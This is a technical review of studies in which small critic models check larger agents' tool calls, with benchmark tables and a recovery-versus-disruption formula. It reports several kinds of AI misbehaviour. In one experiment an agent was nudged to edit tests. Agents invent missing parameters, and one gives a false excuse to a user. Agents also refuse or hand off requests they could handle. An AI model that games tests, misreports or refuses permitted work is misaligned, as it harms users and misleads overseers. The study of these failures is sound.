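With GPT-5 nano as the actor, the critic's reviews raised the estimated chance of success for both reads and state-changing calls. Among the reads, the effect was positive for identifying the customer and retrieving order details, but the interval for catalogue look-ups included zero. Among the state-changing calls, the intervals were above zero for cancelling an order and changing its items, but not for changing its payment method. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the actor, the average effect across all reads was close to zero, but the effect was positive for calls that retrieved the customer's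 account details.

The results for reads challenge any trigger that covers only state-changing calls. A mistaken look-up damages no records, but the agent may base a later cancellation on the result. But Haiku's near-zero average is a reason to test whether a small critic can improve a much stronger actor's look-ups before paying for it to review them.

Sawarni and colleagues also tested nine triggers for GPT-5 nano, each covering one kind of call. They estimated the gain from each trigger using the recorded conversations, then ran the trigger in 456 new ones. All nine gains were positive by both methods, and in eight cases the directly measured gain fell inside the interval calculated from the recordings. This is good evidence that a single randomised experiment can be used to compare triggers nobody has run yet. One of the nine triggers covered hand-offs to human staff. A hand-off does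 not change the order records, but an agent can use one to give up on a request it could have handled, and, unlike a refusal in a message, a hand-off is easy to detect.

The second experiment used ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which the agent operates a simulated phone with 33 tools for tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. The score allows partial credit. Sawarni and colleagues ran 129 scenarios in eight variants, three times each, with the same actors and reviewer, and reported effects for 49 overlapping groups of calls. The effects varied by type of call and by actor. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call in the "time and calculations" group raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls that build a timestamp from a date and time raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). For calls that convert seconds into hours and minutes,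 the interval included both substantial harm and substantial benefit.

The timestamp result is worth following up but doesn't yet justify writing a trigger. With 49 groups, two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if review had no effect. Sawarni and colleagues note that their intervals don't account for multiple comparisons. A standard correction for 49 groups would widen the timestamp interval to roughly −3 to 16. They recommend confirming such findings in a separate trial, with the comparison chosen in advance.

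Their third experiment randomised bad advice instead of review. Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six attempts at a coding problem, and after each of the first five failures it received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The bad note raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 after the fifth, though the intervals overlap. An honest critic's mistakes differ from deliberate bad advice, but the result is a reason to also measure the harm from wrong objections at different points in a conversation.

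### Reviewing only the difficult conversations

Chen and colleagues try to avoid unnecessary reviews by first deciding whether a conversation is difficult. After each customer message, a router labels the conversation simple or complex. The router is the same model as the agent, with no tools and a small output limit. A conversation is complex if its requests interact, for example "exchange it if the item is available; otherwise refund me". The complex label stays for the rest of the conversation. From then on, the agent's instructions encourage it to clear up conflicts with the customer, and the same model, run separately with more reasoning where possible, checks every state-changing call before execution. This reviewer can keep the call, correct it, block it or ask the customer a question.

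Here a large model reviews its own work, so the results are evidence about when to review, not about whether a small critic can do it. Chen and colleagues ran each τ²-bench task four times and counted it as passed if at least three runs succeeded. Before testing the new system, they had a model read the original agent's conversations and mark the tasks that involved conflicting or interacting demands. The table separates these tasks from the rest, whose figures come from subtracting the marked tasks from the totals.

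| Domain and agent | Simulated customer | Conflict tasks passed | Other tasks passed | All tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Gemini 3.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 37 → 45 of 61 | 30 → 29 of 53 | 67 → 74 of 114 |
| Retail, ChatGPT 5.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 48 → 53 of 61 | 48 → 36 of 53 | 96 → 89 of 114 |
| Retail, Gemini 3.5 | Gemini 3.5 | 41 → 45 of 61 | 48 → 48 of 53 | 89 → 93 of 114 |
| Airline, Gemini 3.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 9 → 13 of 20 | 25 → 26 of 30 | 34 → 39 of 50 |
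| Airline, ChatGPT 5.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 11 → 13 of 20 | 26 → 29 of 30 | 37 → 42 of 50 |

Results on the conflict tasks improved in all five set-ups, which supports concentrating review on them. But with ChatGPT 5.5 on retail, the system lost 12 of the other 53 tasks and did worse overall. Chen and colleagues say that routine requests can dilute or mask the benefit, but dilution could only shrink a gain, not turn it into a loss. They also report that the router sent only conflict tasks for extra control, so the loss on the other tasks remains unexplained, and it looks too large to be chance alone. A company copying this design should measure its routine conversations separately, because an overall average could hide a similar loss.

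The router was also much less active on retail than the description suggests. In the first set-up, it sent 21 of the 61 conflict tasks down the complex path at least once, but only in 29 of those 21 tasks' 84 runs. It raised no false alarms on routine tasks, but it missed most of the conversations it was meant to find, although it was instructed to choose "complex" when unsure. Since most runs didn't receive the extra checks, it is hard to credit them with the whole gain of eight tasks. On airline tasks, with the same agent and customer models, the router sent all 80 runs of the conflict tasks down the complex path.

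Of the 80 airline runs, 49 took the complex path at the customer's first message and 31 took it later, for instance after a look-up or when the customer changed their mind. In retail, most took it later. A router that judges only the opening request would miss these later cases.

### Extending the trigger beyond state-changing calls

State-changing calls remain the sensible starting point because mistakes there are the hardest to undo. Several errors that this trigger misses leave a signal that ordinary code can detect. A hand-off to human staff is a tool call, so it can go on the same list as cancellations and refunds. A tool error can trigger a review of whatever the agent proposes next. Chen and colleagues' system also has a rule for one kind of omission. If the customer has approved a change and the agent asks for confirmation again, the system prompts the agent to make the call.

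Refusals in plain messages are harder to detect. The actor could label each message as a question, information or a refusal, and the critic could then review the refusals. The actor may mislabel some refusals, so someone should check a sample of the messages it labels as information. Sawarni and colleagues randomise only at fixed points, such as tool calls, and say that triggers based on the meaning of a message would first need a validated detector.

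A company can adapt the coin toss to its own agent and critic by still reviewing every state-changing call and randomising only the reviews of look-ups and ordinary messages. The experiment then measures what those additional reviews add when the riskiest calls are already covered.

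## What the critic reads, what it says, and how the actor revises

When the trigger fires, the software holds back the actor's proposal and sends it to the critic. Jiang and colleagues describe one turn of the conversation as follows:

1. The actor reads the history hₜ, which runs up to the latest message or tool result, and proposes an action: âₜ ~ π_A(· | hₜ).
2. The trigger sets δₜ to 1 if the critic should review the proposal and to 0 if not.
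3. If δₜ = 1, the critic reads the history and the proposal and writes a comment: cₜ = C_θ(hₜ, âₜ).
4. The actor reads the history, its own proposal and the comment, and writes the action again: aₜ ~ π_A(· | hₜ, âₜ, cₜ).
5. The software executes aₜ. If δₜ = 0, aₜ is the original proposal.

Here π_A is the actor and C_θ is the critic, with trainable weights θ. The sign "~" means that the actor draws its action from a range of possible ones, so the same history can lead to different proposals. (δ is only a switch here and has nothing to do with the δ in the reinforcement-learning formula.)

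Nothing checks aₜ before it runs. Each review allows one revision, and the critic cannot block the result, so if the actor repeats its mistake after a sound objection, the mistaken action still runs. If the actor instead asks the customer a question, the critic reviews its next state-changing call separately.

In the pseudocode, the actor writes the action again even when the critic approves it. This adds a call to the expensive model, and the actor could get a correct action wrong the second time. Executing the approved action unchanged would be safer, but the software would need to tell approvals from objections, and the published prompts don't ask for a verdict in any fixed form. Having the critic end its comment with "approve" or "object" would fix this and make interventions easy to count.

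### The critic's instructions

On τ-bench, the critic receives the proposed action, the domain policy, the conversation so far and the current time. Its instructions are to confirm that the agent is handling valid requests correctly and hasn't invented a rule, and to make sure that the agent declines requests that break the policy.

The prompt closes with the narrower question of whether the action and its arguments "fully comply with the domain policy". An agent that wrongly refuses a refund has arguably broken no rule, so a critic that answers only this question might approve the refusal. A company that cares about wrong refusals could add a question such as "Does the policy allow what the customer is asking for?"

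The τ-bench prompt does not include the tool descriptions or the product catalogue, so the critic has to infer what the agent can do from the policy and the conversation.

On UserBench, the critic should also explain how to improve a poor recommendation, and object if the agent recommends a second option for the same travel aspect. It should tell the agent to ask about important preferences that are still unknown, but it must not introduce preferences of its own. It therefore has to identify important preferences the user hasn't mentioned without making any up, and the prompt doesn't specify how many the user has. The list of options the critic receives could help. For example, if the remaining cars differ in insurance and the user hasn't mentioned it, the agent could reasonably ask about it.

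### What the critic left to the actor

In the retail example, a customer has ordered five items: an action camera ($481.50), a patio umbrella ($288.82), a backpack ($193.38), a desk lamp ($150.01) and a T-shirt ($53.27). The total is $1,166.98, but the customer's card has only $1,131 left. The shop doesn't allow splitting an order between two cards, so the customer asks to drop the most expensive item. The actor is about to reply that it can't remove single items, and the customer can cancel the whole order or change the payment method.

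By Jiang and colleagues' summary, the critic objects that this leads to cancellation too early. It suggests looking for other ways to change the order, such as switching to cheaper variants. The actor then searches the catalogue and finds three:

| Item | Ordered | Cheaper variant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action camera | $481.50 | $466.75 | $14.75 |
| Desk lamp | $150.01 | $135.24 | $14.77 |
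| T-shirt | $53.27 | $46.66 | $6.61 |

The customer needed to save at least $35.98. No two of the swaps would have saved enough, but all three together save $36.13 and bring the total to $1,130.85, which is 15 cents under the limit.

The critic pointed out a kind of change that the actor had overlooked. It didn't need information about which products had cheaper variants or whether the savings would be enough. The actor still had to find the variants, add up the prices, get the customer's agreement and make the change. Naming one permitted option that the agent hasn't tried is much easier than ruling out all of them, and a small critic may be able to do it. Jiang and colleagues call the actor's claim about removing items incorrect, but the solution didn't remove any. The actor's clearer mistake was leaving swaps off the list of options.

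The Las Vegas booking left the actor less to do. Ruling out the travel certificate left only the gift card. (The customer had also asked to remove a checked bag and get a refund for it, and the published summary doesn't mention how the agent dealt with that.)

If the critic only rules out one of 18 options, the actor still needs a reason to choose among the other 17. In one UserBench example, a user wants to rent a car for two drivers and is worried about losing the insurance that comes with a credit card. The actor recommends a car without a waiver covering belongings. The critic points to the missing insurance and adds that the actor hasn't properly considered the two drivers. Both points match fields that the actor can look up, and it finds the best car on its next try.

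### Five kinds of comment

The table shows five forms that a comment on the Las Vegas booking could take. The wording is invented.

| Form | Example | What the actor still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare block | "Rejected." | What is wrong and what to do about it |
| General warning | "This may break the payment rules." | Which rule, and what to do about it |
| Specific objection | "A certificate can't be used for a flight change." | Which payment method is allowed |
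| Replacement action | The same booking call, with the gift card | Whether the replacement is right |
| Question for the user | "Ask the customer which gift card or credit card to use." | What to do with the answer |

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, compared a generic and a specific message sent to an agent after its tool call is blocked. Their simulated users make incomplete requests, and the agent often guesses the missing details. For example, a user asks to fly to Sydney without giving a date, and the agent makes one up. A detector reads each tool call before execution and blocks any call that contains an invented value. From the generic message, the agent learns only that the system blocked the call because of a hallucination. The specific message also names the invented parameter.

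The detector is a small add-on to the agent's own model that reads the model's internal states, so it can't be used with a proprietary actor. The comparison between the two messages is still useful because the same detector was used for both. The table gives the results for 500 conversations on familiar kinds of task. Precision is the share of executed parameters that were correct, and recall is the share of required parameters that the agent executed correctly.

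| Measure (%) | No blocking | Generic message | Specific message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 49.7 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| Recall | 54.8 | 41.9 | 54.4 |
| Successful conversations | 16.4 | 20.3 | 22.1 |
| Valid calls blocked by mistake | – | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Recovery after a block | – | 23.9 | 37.0 |

Both messages made the executed calls more accurate. The generic one also lowered recall by nearly 13 points, because agents that didn't know what was wrong often failed to complete the task. Naming the parameter recovered almost all of that loss. The difference between the two messages in successful conversations is too small to separate from chance. The detector didn't change, so the drop in mistaken blocks presumably reflects the different calls that agents made after a clearer message.

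On unfamiliar tools, the specific message again gave higher precision (66.8% versus 62.3%) and recall (25.3% versus 21.3%), but only about 2% of conversations succeeded under any condition. The agents were also small models, and the system could block the same call repeatedly. In Asym-AC, the revised action is always executed, so a vague comment would probably block useful work less often and let more errors through.

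How much detail a comment needs depends on the error. *ToolCritic* (2025), a study of tool use in dialogue, found that generic error descriptions helped less than full feedback. A short label may be enough when the agent calls a tool too early, but a comment on a wrong argument has to identify the argument and explain the problem.

#### Adding the permitted alternatives

Saying exactly what is wrong may still not be enough. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 50 short text-based games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and ordinary code rejected the plan if any command was impossible, such as opening a chest that was already open. The model had up to four attempts, and Ray and Goyal varied the feedback it received after a failure.

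| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: games solved | Llama-3.1-8B: games solved |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 28% | 16% |
| Which command failed, and what it was | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus up to 12 permitted commands | 70–72% | 58% |

Most of the gain came from the list of permitted commands. Whether the model received this information as prose or as a structured record made little difference. The games are an easy case, since the code's objections were always correct and every plan started again from a fresh state. But a customer-service system could often provide a similar list. Ordinary code can look up the payment methods in a customer's profile and remove the ones the policy rules out. In the retail example, it could have listed the cheaper variants with their prices. The critic would then only need to explain the problem and attach the list.

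#### Replacement actions

Supplying the right action goes further, but if a small critic writes the replacement, the company gets a small model's answer to a problem it is paying for a large model to solve. In experiments by Sawarni and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the reviewers could replace a call, but they were at least as capable as the agent. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, instruct their 4-billion-parameter critic to give an analysis and advice, and forbid it from writing the action. They warn that on self-contained problems, a critic trained on final results can learn to solve the task and have the agent copy its solution, which makes the critic less useful with other agents and tasks.

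A critic can also choose between actions the actor has drafted. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a reviewer reads tool calls before execution and either comments on them or picks one of several candidates. A conversation allows only one executed action, but the actor can draft several first. The critic's job is then closer to choosing among many answers, a task on which Saad-Falcon and colleagues got good results from small verifiers. The extra drafts also add to the cost of running the actor.

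The best form of comment may vary from one turn to the next. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent conversations many times, intervening at each step in four ways, including a critique with a corrected action and a replacement action from a stronger model. The steps where one form helped most were only weakly related to the steps where another did (correlations between 0.02 and 0.19). A company that finds a good trigger using specific objections should therefore test it again if it switches to replacement actions.

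#### Questions for the customer

If the actor is missing a fact that only the customer knows, the comment should instruct it to ask. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh give an example in which a user asks for a morning alarm without giving a time. The agent picks 6:00 on three weekdays. The system blocks the call and names both invented parameters, but doesn't instruct the agent to stop guessing, and the agent then tries 7:00 every day.

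In another example, the user asks for a meeting without giving a date, time or length. After the system blocks its first call, the agent asks for the day and time but still makes up the length. The system blocks the call again, and the agent tells the user that it is having trouble with the calendar system. A comment such as "Ask for the date, the time and the length" might have prevented the second guess and the false excuse.

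### Where the comment goes

The actor may react differently to the same comment depending on where it appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested error messages on 13 open models and found that recovery varied with the message's position, the history kept with it and how the turns were divided. Keeping the failed exchange and adding a new user turn prevented a severe failure in which Llama stopped, but this wasn't the best choice for every model.

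Keeping the rejected call in view can also lead the actor to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), all six small models tested became more likely to write a failed call again once the call and its error message were in the transcript. On one set of tool-use problems, they reproduced it word for word 19% of the time, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, regardless of what the error message said. Large proprietary actors may not behave this way, but Asym-AC shows the actor its own rejected proposal, so counting how often the actor repeats one would be useful. If repeats are common, the software could describe the rejected call in words instead of showing it in full.

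The designer must also decide whether the exchange stays in the history for later turns. Jiang and colleagues say that the comment is added to the context, but their pseudocode carries only the final action and its result into the next turn. Polezhaev and colleagues send the comment as a user message labelled "Critic feedback:" and keep it in the history. The label matters because the customer's messages are also user messages. Keeping the comment may stop the actor from repeating a mistake, but a wrong comment will also stay in the history.

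### Failures to look for in the logs

To see what went wrong at this step, the company needs to log the actor's proposal, the critic's comment, the revised action and the tool results separately. If it logs only the executed action, it can't tell whether the critic changed anything.

#### The actor ignores sound advice

It is easiest to see that the actor ignored a comment when the comment is about a tool call. If the critic objected and the revised call has the same arguments as the proposal, the actor didn't act on the objection. Someone then needs to check whether the objection was right, because the actor should ignore a bad one.

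Asking the actor to acknowledge each comment may not help. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems, with one model solving and another reviewing. When the solver had to acknowledge the reviewer's advice, its rate of neglecting the advice rose from 0.488 to 0.792, and the share of problems solved fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could acknowledge the advice and still leave its answer unchanged. Putting the feedback into the solver's working context gave better final results, but did not improve every measure of whether the solver used the advice. To judge whether a customer-service agent has used a comment, the arguments of its revised tool call are better evidence than what it writes about the comment.

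#### The actor follows wrong advice

Here the log shows a valid proposal from the actor, a mistaken objection from the critic, and a revised action that is worse than the original. Counting changed calls won't reveal this failure, because successful corrections also change calls. To tell the two apart, someone has to check the original proposal against the policy.

*XYEval* (2026) gave agents misleading suggestions from users. Most of the agents that ended up with wrong answers went along with the suggestion early on, and some later presented it as their own. A similar sign in customer service would be an agent telling the customer about a rule that appears in the critic's comment but not in the policy.

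The same model can accept false criticism and reject valid criticism. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) had models judge a grader's claim that a draft contained an error. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 accepted the claim every time the draft was correct. Yet in one set of 200 trials where the claim was right, the model rejected it 160 times. Telling an actor to trust the critic more, or to trust it less, may therefore trade one error for the other without helping it tell good objections from bad ones. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) likewise found that warning agents about unreliable tool feedback helped only a little when the feedback kept misleading them.

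A more practical safeguard is to have the critic quote the clause behind each objection. Ordinary code can then check that the quotation is in the policy before the actor sees the comment. This would catch invented rules but not real rules that the critic misapplies, as it did in the Las Vegas booking.

#### The critic accepts the actor's account of the facts

Suppose the actor writes that a ticket is refundable and proposes a refund. If the critic sees only this message, it may approve a refund that the booking record would rule out. In Jiang and colleagues' notation, the history includes tool results, so the critic should be able to compare the proposal with the record. But if the software passes on only the messages between the agent and the customer, the critic has to rely on the actor's summary. A sign of this in the logs is an approval that repeats a claim from the actor for which there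 is no tool result.

The critic has to check that the customer gave a value for the purpose the agent is using it for. Checking only that the value appears in the conversation isn't reliable. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that 51.1% of the values their agents had invented for a parameter also appeared somewhere in the conversation. For instance, an agent could take the date a customer gave for one flight and use it for another.

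The critic used by Li and colleagues checks the agent's work in a copy of the environment, restored to the step under review. A company may not be able to copy its live systems, but its software can usually fetch the relevant record again with a read-only call and give it to the critic together with the proposal.

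## Measuring failures corrected against successes spoiled

A critic can fix a mistake in one customer's refund and cause one in another's, so a company has to run the same tasks with and without the critic and count both the failures it corrects and the successes it spoils. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) sort the outcomes into four groups in *The Intervention Paradox*.

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
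|---|---|---|
| Fails without the critic | A | C (recovered) |
| Succeeds without the critic | B (disrupted) | D |

Of N tasks, F = A + C fail without the critic and S = B + D succeed. Three rates follow from these counts:

- the baseline failure rate, p = F/N
- the recovery rate, r = C/F
- the disruption rate, d = B/S

The critic adds C successes and removes B, so the success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Since C = r·p·N and B = d·(1 − p)·N,

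change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive only if

p > d / (r + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. An actor that fails less often than this does better without the critic.

Vasudev and colleagues tried the formula on a pilot of 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks also used in the Reflexion experiments. Their agent failed about 89% of the time on its own. With the critic, it recovered about 12% of its failures and lost about 56% of its successes. The critic should help because the agent's failure rate is above the break-even rate of 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. The formula gives a gain of 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or 4.7 points, which matches the gain they measured.

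That match doesn't support the formula, because all the figures come from the same runs and the formula only rearranges them. A more useful test is whether a pilot's result holds on a larger set. On all 202 tasks, the same kind of intervention gained at most 2.1 points. The pilot also showed a gain, but it was more than twice as large.

A pilot this small can't establish a gain of a few points, though it is much better at detecting a collapse in performance. The percentages are consistent with 150 pairs of runs, with 16 recoveries and nine disruptions. If the critic made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time.

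Random variation also inflates r and d. The agent and the simulated customer behave differently from run to run, so a task that succeeds half the time will often fail in one run and succeed in the next, even without a critic. Running the actor alone twice and comparing the results shows how many apparent recoveries and disruptions come from chance.

### What the τ-bench gain could hide

Jiang and colleagues report success rates but no recovery or disruption rates, and many combinations of the two would produce the same gain. On τ-bench retail, the actor alone failed 30.4% of episodes, and the fine-tuned critic raised success by 7.0 points. If one assumes a disruption rate of 3%, the recovery rate must have been

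r = (0.070 + 0.696 × 0.03) / 0.304 ≈ 0.30

The table repeats the calculation for other disruption rates. All four are assumptions. The last column applies the same r and d to a stronger actor.

| Assumed disruption rate | Implied recovery rate | Break-even failure rate | Change for an actor that succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0% | +1.2 points |
| 1% | 25% | 4% | +0.3 points |
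| 3% | 30% | 9% | −1.4 points |
| 10% | 46% | 18% | −7.2 points |

Even a decent critic can produce a disruption rate of 3%. With two state-changing calls per conversation, the rate reaches 3% if the critic wrongly objects to 5% of valid calls and the actor acts on 30% of those false objections.

The rates would probably change with the actor. A stronger actor may leave failures that are harder to repair, which would lower r, but it may also be better at ignoring bad advice, which would lower d. The last column shows a risk, not a forecast. In the retail experiments by Chen and colleagues, the same extra checks gained seven tasks for an agent that had failed 41% of its tasks and lost seven for an agent that had failed 16%. The formula would produce this pattern if both agents had similar r and d, but the models differ, so there could be other reasons.

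The formula also gives recoveries and disruptions equal weight, but a company may mind a wrongly cancelled order more than an unfinished request. If one disruption cancels out the benefit of w recoveries, the break-even rate becomes wd / (r + wd). With r = 0.30 and d = 0.03, increasing w from 1 to 2 raises the break-even rate from 9% to 17%.

### An accurate critic that did harm

Vasudev and colleagues at the company Writer trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to read an agent's steps and estimate the chance of failure. They used 7,636 training steps, each labelled by whether the agent eventually completed the task. On new tasks the critic's AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it rates a randomly chosen step from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time. A critic with 14 billion parameters did slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the narrow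 range of training data.

When the estimated risk passed 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. Vasudev and colleagues tested each method with the critic's raw estimates and with estimates they had rescaled to correct for overconfidence, which made four variants. The agent could take up to 15 actions, and the critic could intervene up to three times.

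Three agents attempted 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents; 30 GAIA questions, which require tools such as web search; and the 202 ALFWorld tasks. The table shows success rates for the agent alone and for the best and worst of the four variants.

| Benchmark and agent | Alone (%) | Best variant (%) | Worst variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
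| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

No variant beat the agent alone on HotpotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost as much as 34.5 points. On ALFWorld, where all three agents nearly always failed, the best variants gained 0.5 to 2.8 points. Three of the 12 results there are slightly below the baseline, although Vasudev and colleagues write that no intervention did harm.

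"Small Critics for Large Actors" reports p = 0.014 for the 2.8-point gain, from a one-sided test. If that figure doesn't account for the four variants tried, a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.056. The paper treats the result only as evidence of the effect's direction.

Qwen's frequent failures on GAIA weren't enough to make the critic useful. Qwen failed 81% of the questions on its own, and every variant made its results worse. But with 30 questions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points, so the smaller losses are uncertain.

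#### Recoveries and disruptions for each agent

To find out how much a perfect predictor could gain, Vasudev and colleagues counted only the interventions in HotpotQA runs that had failed without the critic. Success rose by 4.0 to 7.7 points. This gain is the share of all tasks that the critic recovered, so subtracting the actual change in success gives the share that it disrupted. The table does this for the variant that undid actions and used rescaled estimates. (The paper also prints total counts of recoveries and disruptions, but these imply a net gain for Qwen and GLM, which contradicts the success rates.)

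| Agent | Failed alone | Recovered, of all tasks | Disrupted, of all tasks | r | d | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43.0% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 18% | 18% | 49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.7% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36.0% | 4.0% | 29.5% | 11% | 46% | 81% |

MiniMax and GLM failed at fairly similar rates on their own, and the critic recovered about as many tasks for each. MiniMax did far worse with the critic because it lost nearly half of its successes. A company therefore can't assume that a disruption rate measured on another actor will apply to its own.

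Always picking the better of two complete runs would have gained 11.0 points for Qwen, 6.7 for GLM and 11.0 for MiniMax. If both runs were unaided, as the description suggests, these figures also measure how much two runs differ by chance. For Qwen, a second run would then turn failure into success on 11% of tasks and, by symmetry, success into failure on another 11%. The critic's disruption rate of 10.0% for Qwen is no higher than that. Qwen's small loss came from recovering fewer tasks than a fresh attempt would have. MiniMax's disruption rate of 29.5% is far higher than chance would explain.

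#### Why good predictions didn't help

AUROC measures how well a critic ranks risky steps above safe ones, but not how often the critic will interrupt a good run, which depends on the cut-off. In one set of 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly on its own, yet the critic intervened at least three times on 78. So at least 36 of the questions Qwen could answer alone drew three or more interventions.

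All the disruptions that Vasudev and colleagues traced began in the first two steps of runs where the agent had been about to answer correctly. In one run, the agent was asked which Roseanne star is in Scream 2 and immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, the agent ran a search instead, and the search triggered another intervention. The agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotpotQA, interventions raised the share of MiniMax runs ending without an answer from 3.3% to 46.1%.

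Vasudev and colleagues recommend blocking interventions in the first two steps, but this advice may not carry over to other tasks. On ALFWorld, Qwen's success rate fell to 4.3% when the software could undo only late actions, compared with 7.9% when it could undo early ones too. In question answering, the first step is often the final answer. In customer service, a rule based on the step number would protect the wrong turns, because the first steps are usually greetings and look-ups, and the correct action that a critic might spoil comes later.

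They also replaced the critic with random interventions, using Qwen on HotpotQA:

| Rule for intervening | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0 |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3 |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7 |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0 |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0 |
| Critic, 60% cut-off | 51.0 |
| Critic, 70% cut-off | 54.0 |

At the 60% cut-off, the critic beat random interruption by only two points, even though it could predict failure well. The gap is uncertain, since the main experiment gave 54.7% for the same cut-off. But a random control is easy to run, and any company testing a critic could include one. If random interruptions do as well as the critic's, the critic's predictions are not helping the actor.

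Changing the message didn't reliably help either. Vasudev and colleagues had the agent's own model write an explanation to replace the standard warning. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its unaided 57.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. In another test, they removed the warning's text. Since this variant lets the action stand, the agent should then have performed as it does alone. Qwen scored 52.0%, five points below its unaided rate, so some of the smaller differences in these experiments may be noise.

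#### How Asym-AC's comments differ

The critic in these experiments outputs only a number, so the agent learns that something may be wrong but not what. Even the longer explanations came from a model that had to guess why the risk was high. The critic in Asym-AC reads the policy and can name a rule, a field or a missing option. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's agents also did better with specific messages than with generic ones.

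Bad objections also have less opportunity to do damage in Asym-AC. Under its stated trigger, it reviews fewer turns, and the actor can go ahead with its original action after an objection. Vasudev and colleagues' critic could also interrupt the actor's second attempt.

These are good reasons to expect a lower disruption rate from Asym-AC, but Jiang and colleagues haven't published the rate. The losses in *The Intervention Paradox* show that measuring a critic's accuracy on recorded steps can't replace testing it with the actor, though they don't show that specific comments are harmful.

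### A gain from one domain

*Reinforced Agent*, by Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh at Apple, is closer to Asym-AC because its reviewer writes comments on proposed tool calls. GPT-4o served as both agent and reviewer, with up to five rounds of feedback. Average success on τ²-bench rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, but results differed sharply across the three domains.

| Domain | Alone (%) | With reviewer (%) | Change (points) |
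|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42.0 | 40.7 | −1.3 |
| Retail | 62.9 | 62.6 | −0.3 |
| Telecom | 41.2 | 64.0 | +22.8 |

The whole gain came from telecom, where the customer also has tools. The reviewer produced no measurable improvement on airline and retail, the domains that Jiang and colleagues used. A more detailed prompt written for τ²-bench did worse on average (52.9%) and lowered retail to 58.5%.

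The reviewer's main fault was rejecting too much. On BFCL, a benchmark of single requests in which the agent only has to make the right tool call, it rejected valid calls as incomplete because they contained no results, even though the review took place before the calls ran. This caused needless extra rounds in 23% of cases. Telling the reviewer that a tool call is complete by itself cut the figure to 8%.

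A related problem appeared on τ²-bench, where policy violations fell from 31% to 18% of failures but "over-verbalization" (the agent saying too much) rose from 10% to 27%. Total failures also fell, so we multiply these shares by the average failure rates to compare counts. Policy violations fell from about 16 to 8 per 100 conversations, while cases of over-verbalization rose from about 5 to 12. The reviewer therefore prevented about as many policy violations as it added cases of over-verbalization.

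#### Helpfulness and harmfulness scores that don't add up

*Reinforced Agent* also scores reviewers on helpfulness (how many errors they correct) and harmfulness (how many they introduce). The best reviewer, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 36.8% for helpfulness and 11.7% for harmfulness, which the Apple researchers describe as a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3 to 1. However, they give two different definitions of these scores, and neither is consistent with their accuracy figures.

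Under the first definition, helpfulness is the share of all test cases in which the reviewer corrected an error by the agent. Helpfulness could not then be 36.8%, because the agent alone was right in 90.9% of cases where a tool was needed and 84.9% of cases where none was suitable, which left too few errors to correct.

Under the second definition, helpfulness is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer corrected, and harmfulness is the share of its correct responses that the reviewer spoiled. These are r and d. For cases where a tool was needed, the formula gives

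0.091 × 0.368 − 0.909 × 0.117 ≈ −0.073

Accuracy should therefore have fallen to 83.6%, but the reported figure is 91.8%. For cases where no tool was suitable, accuracy reportedly rose by 6.1 points, but correcting 36.8% of the errors there would add only 5.6 points, even if the reviewer spoiled no successes.

The figures could be consistent if both scores were shares of the cases where the reviewer objected, but the definitions don't include that restriction. The scores can't be used to estimate r and d until someone publishes the underlying counts.

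The ratio would be a poor guide even with clear definitions. If r is 36.8% and d is 11.7%, the reviewer helps only when the agent fails more than 24% of the time. A reviewer with a ratio of 3 to 1 would therefore lower the accuracy of an agent that is right 91% of the time, because that agent has ten times as many successes to spoil as failures to fix.

### Six successes in 250 episodes

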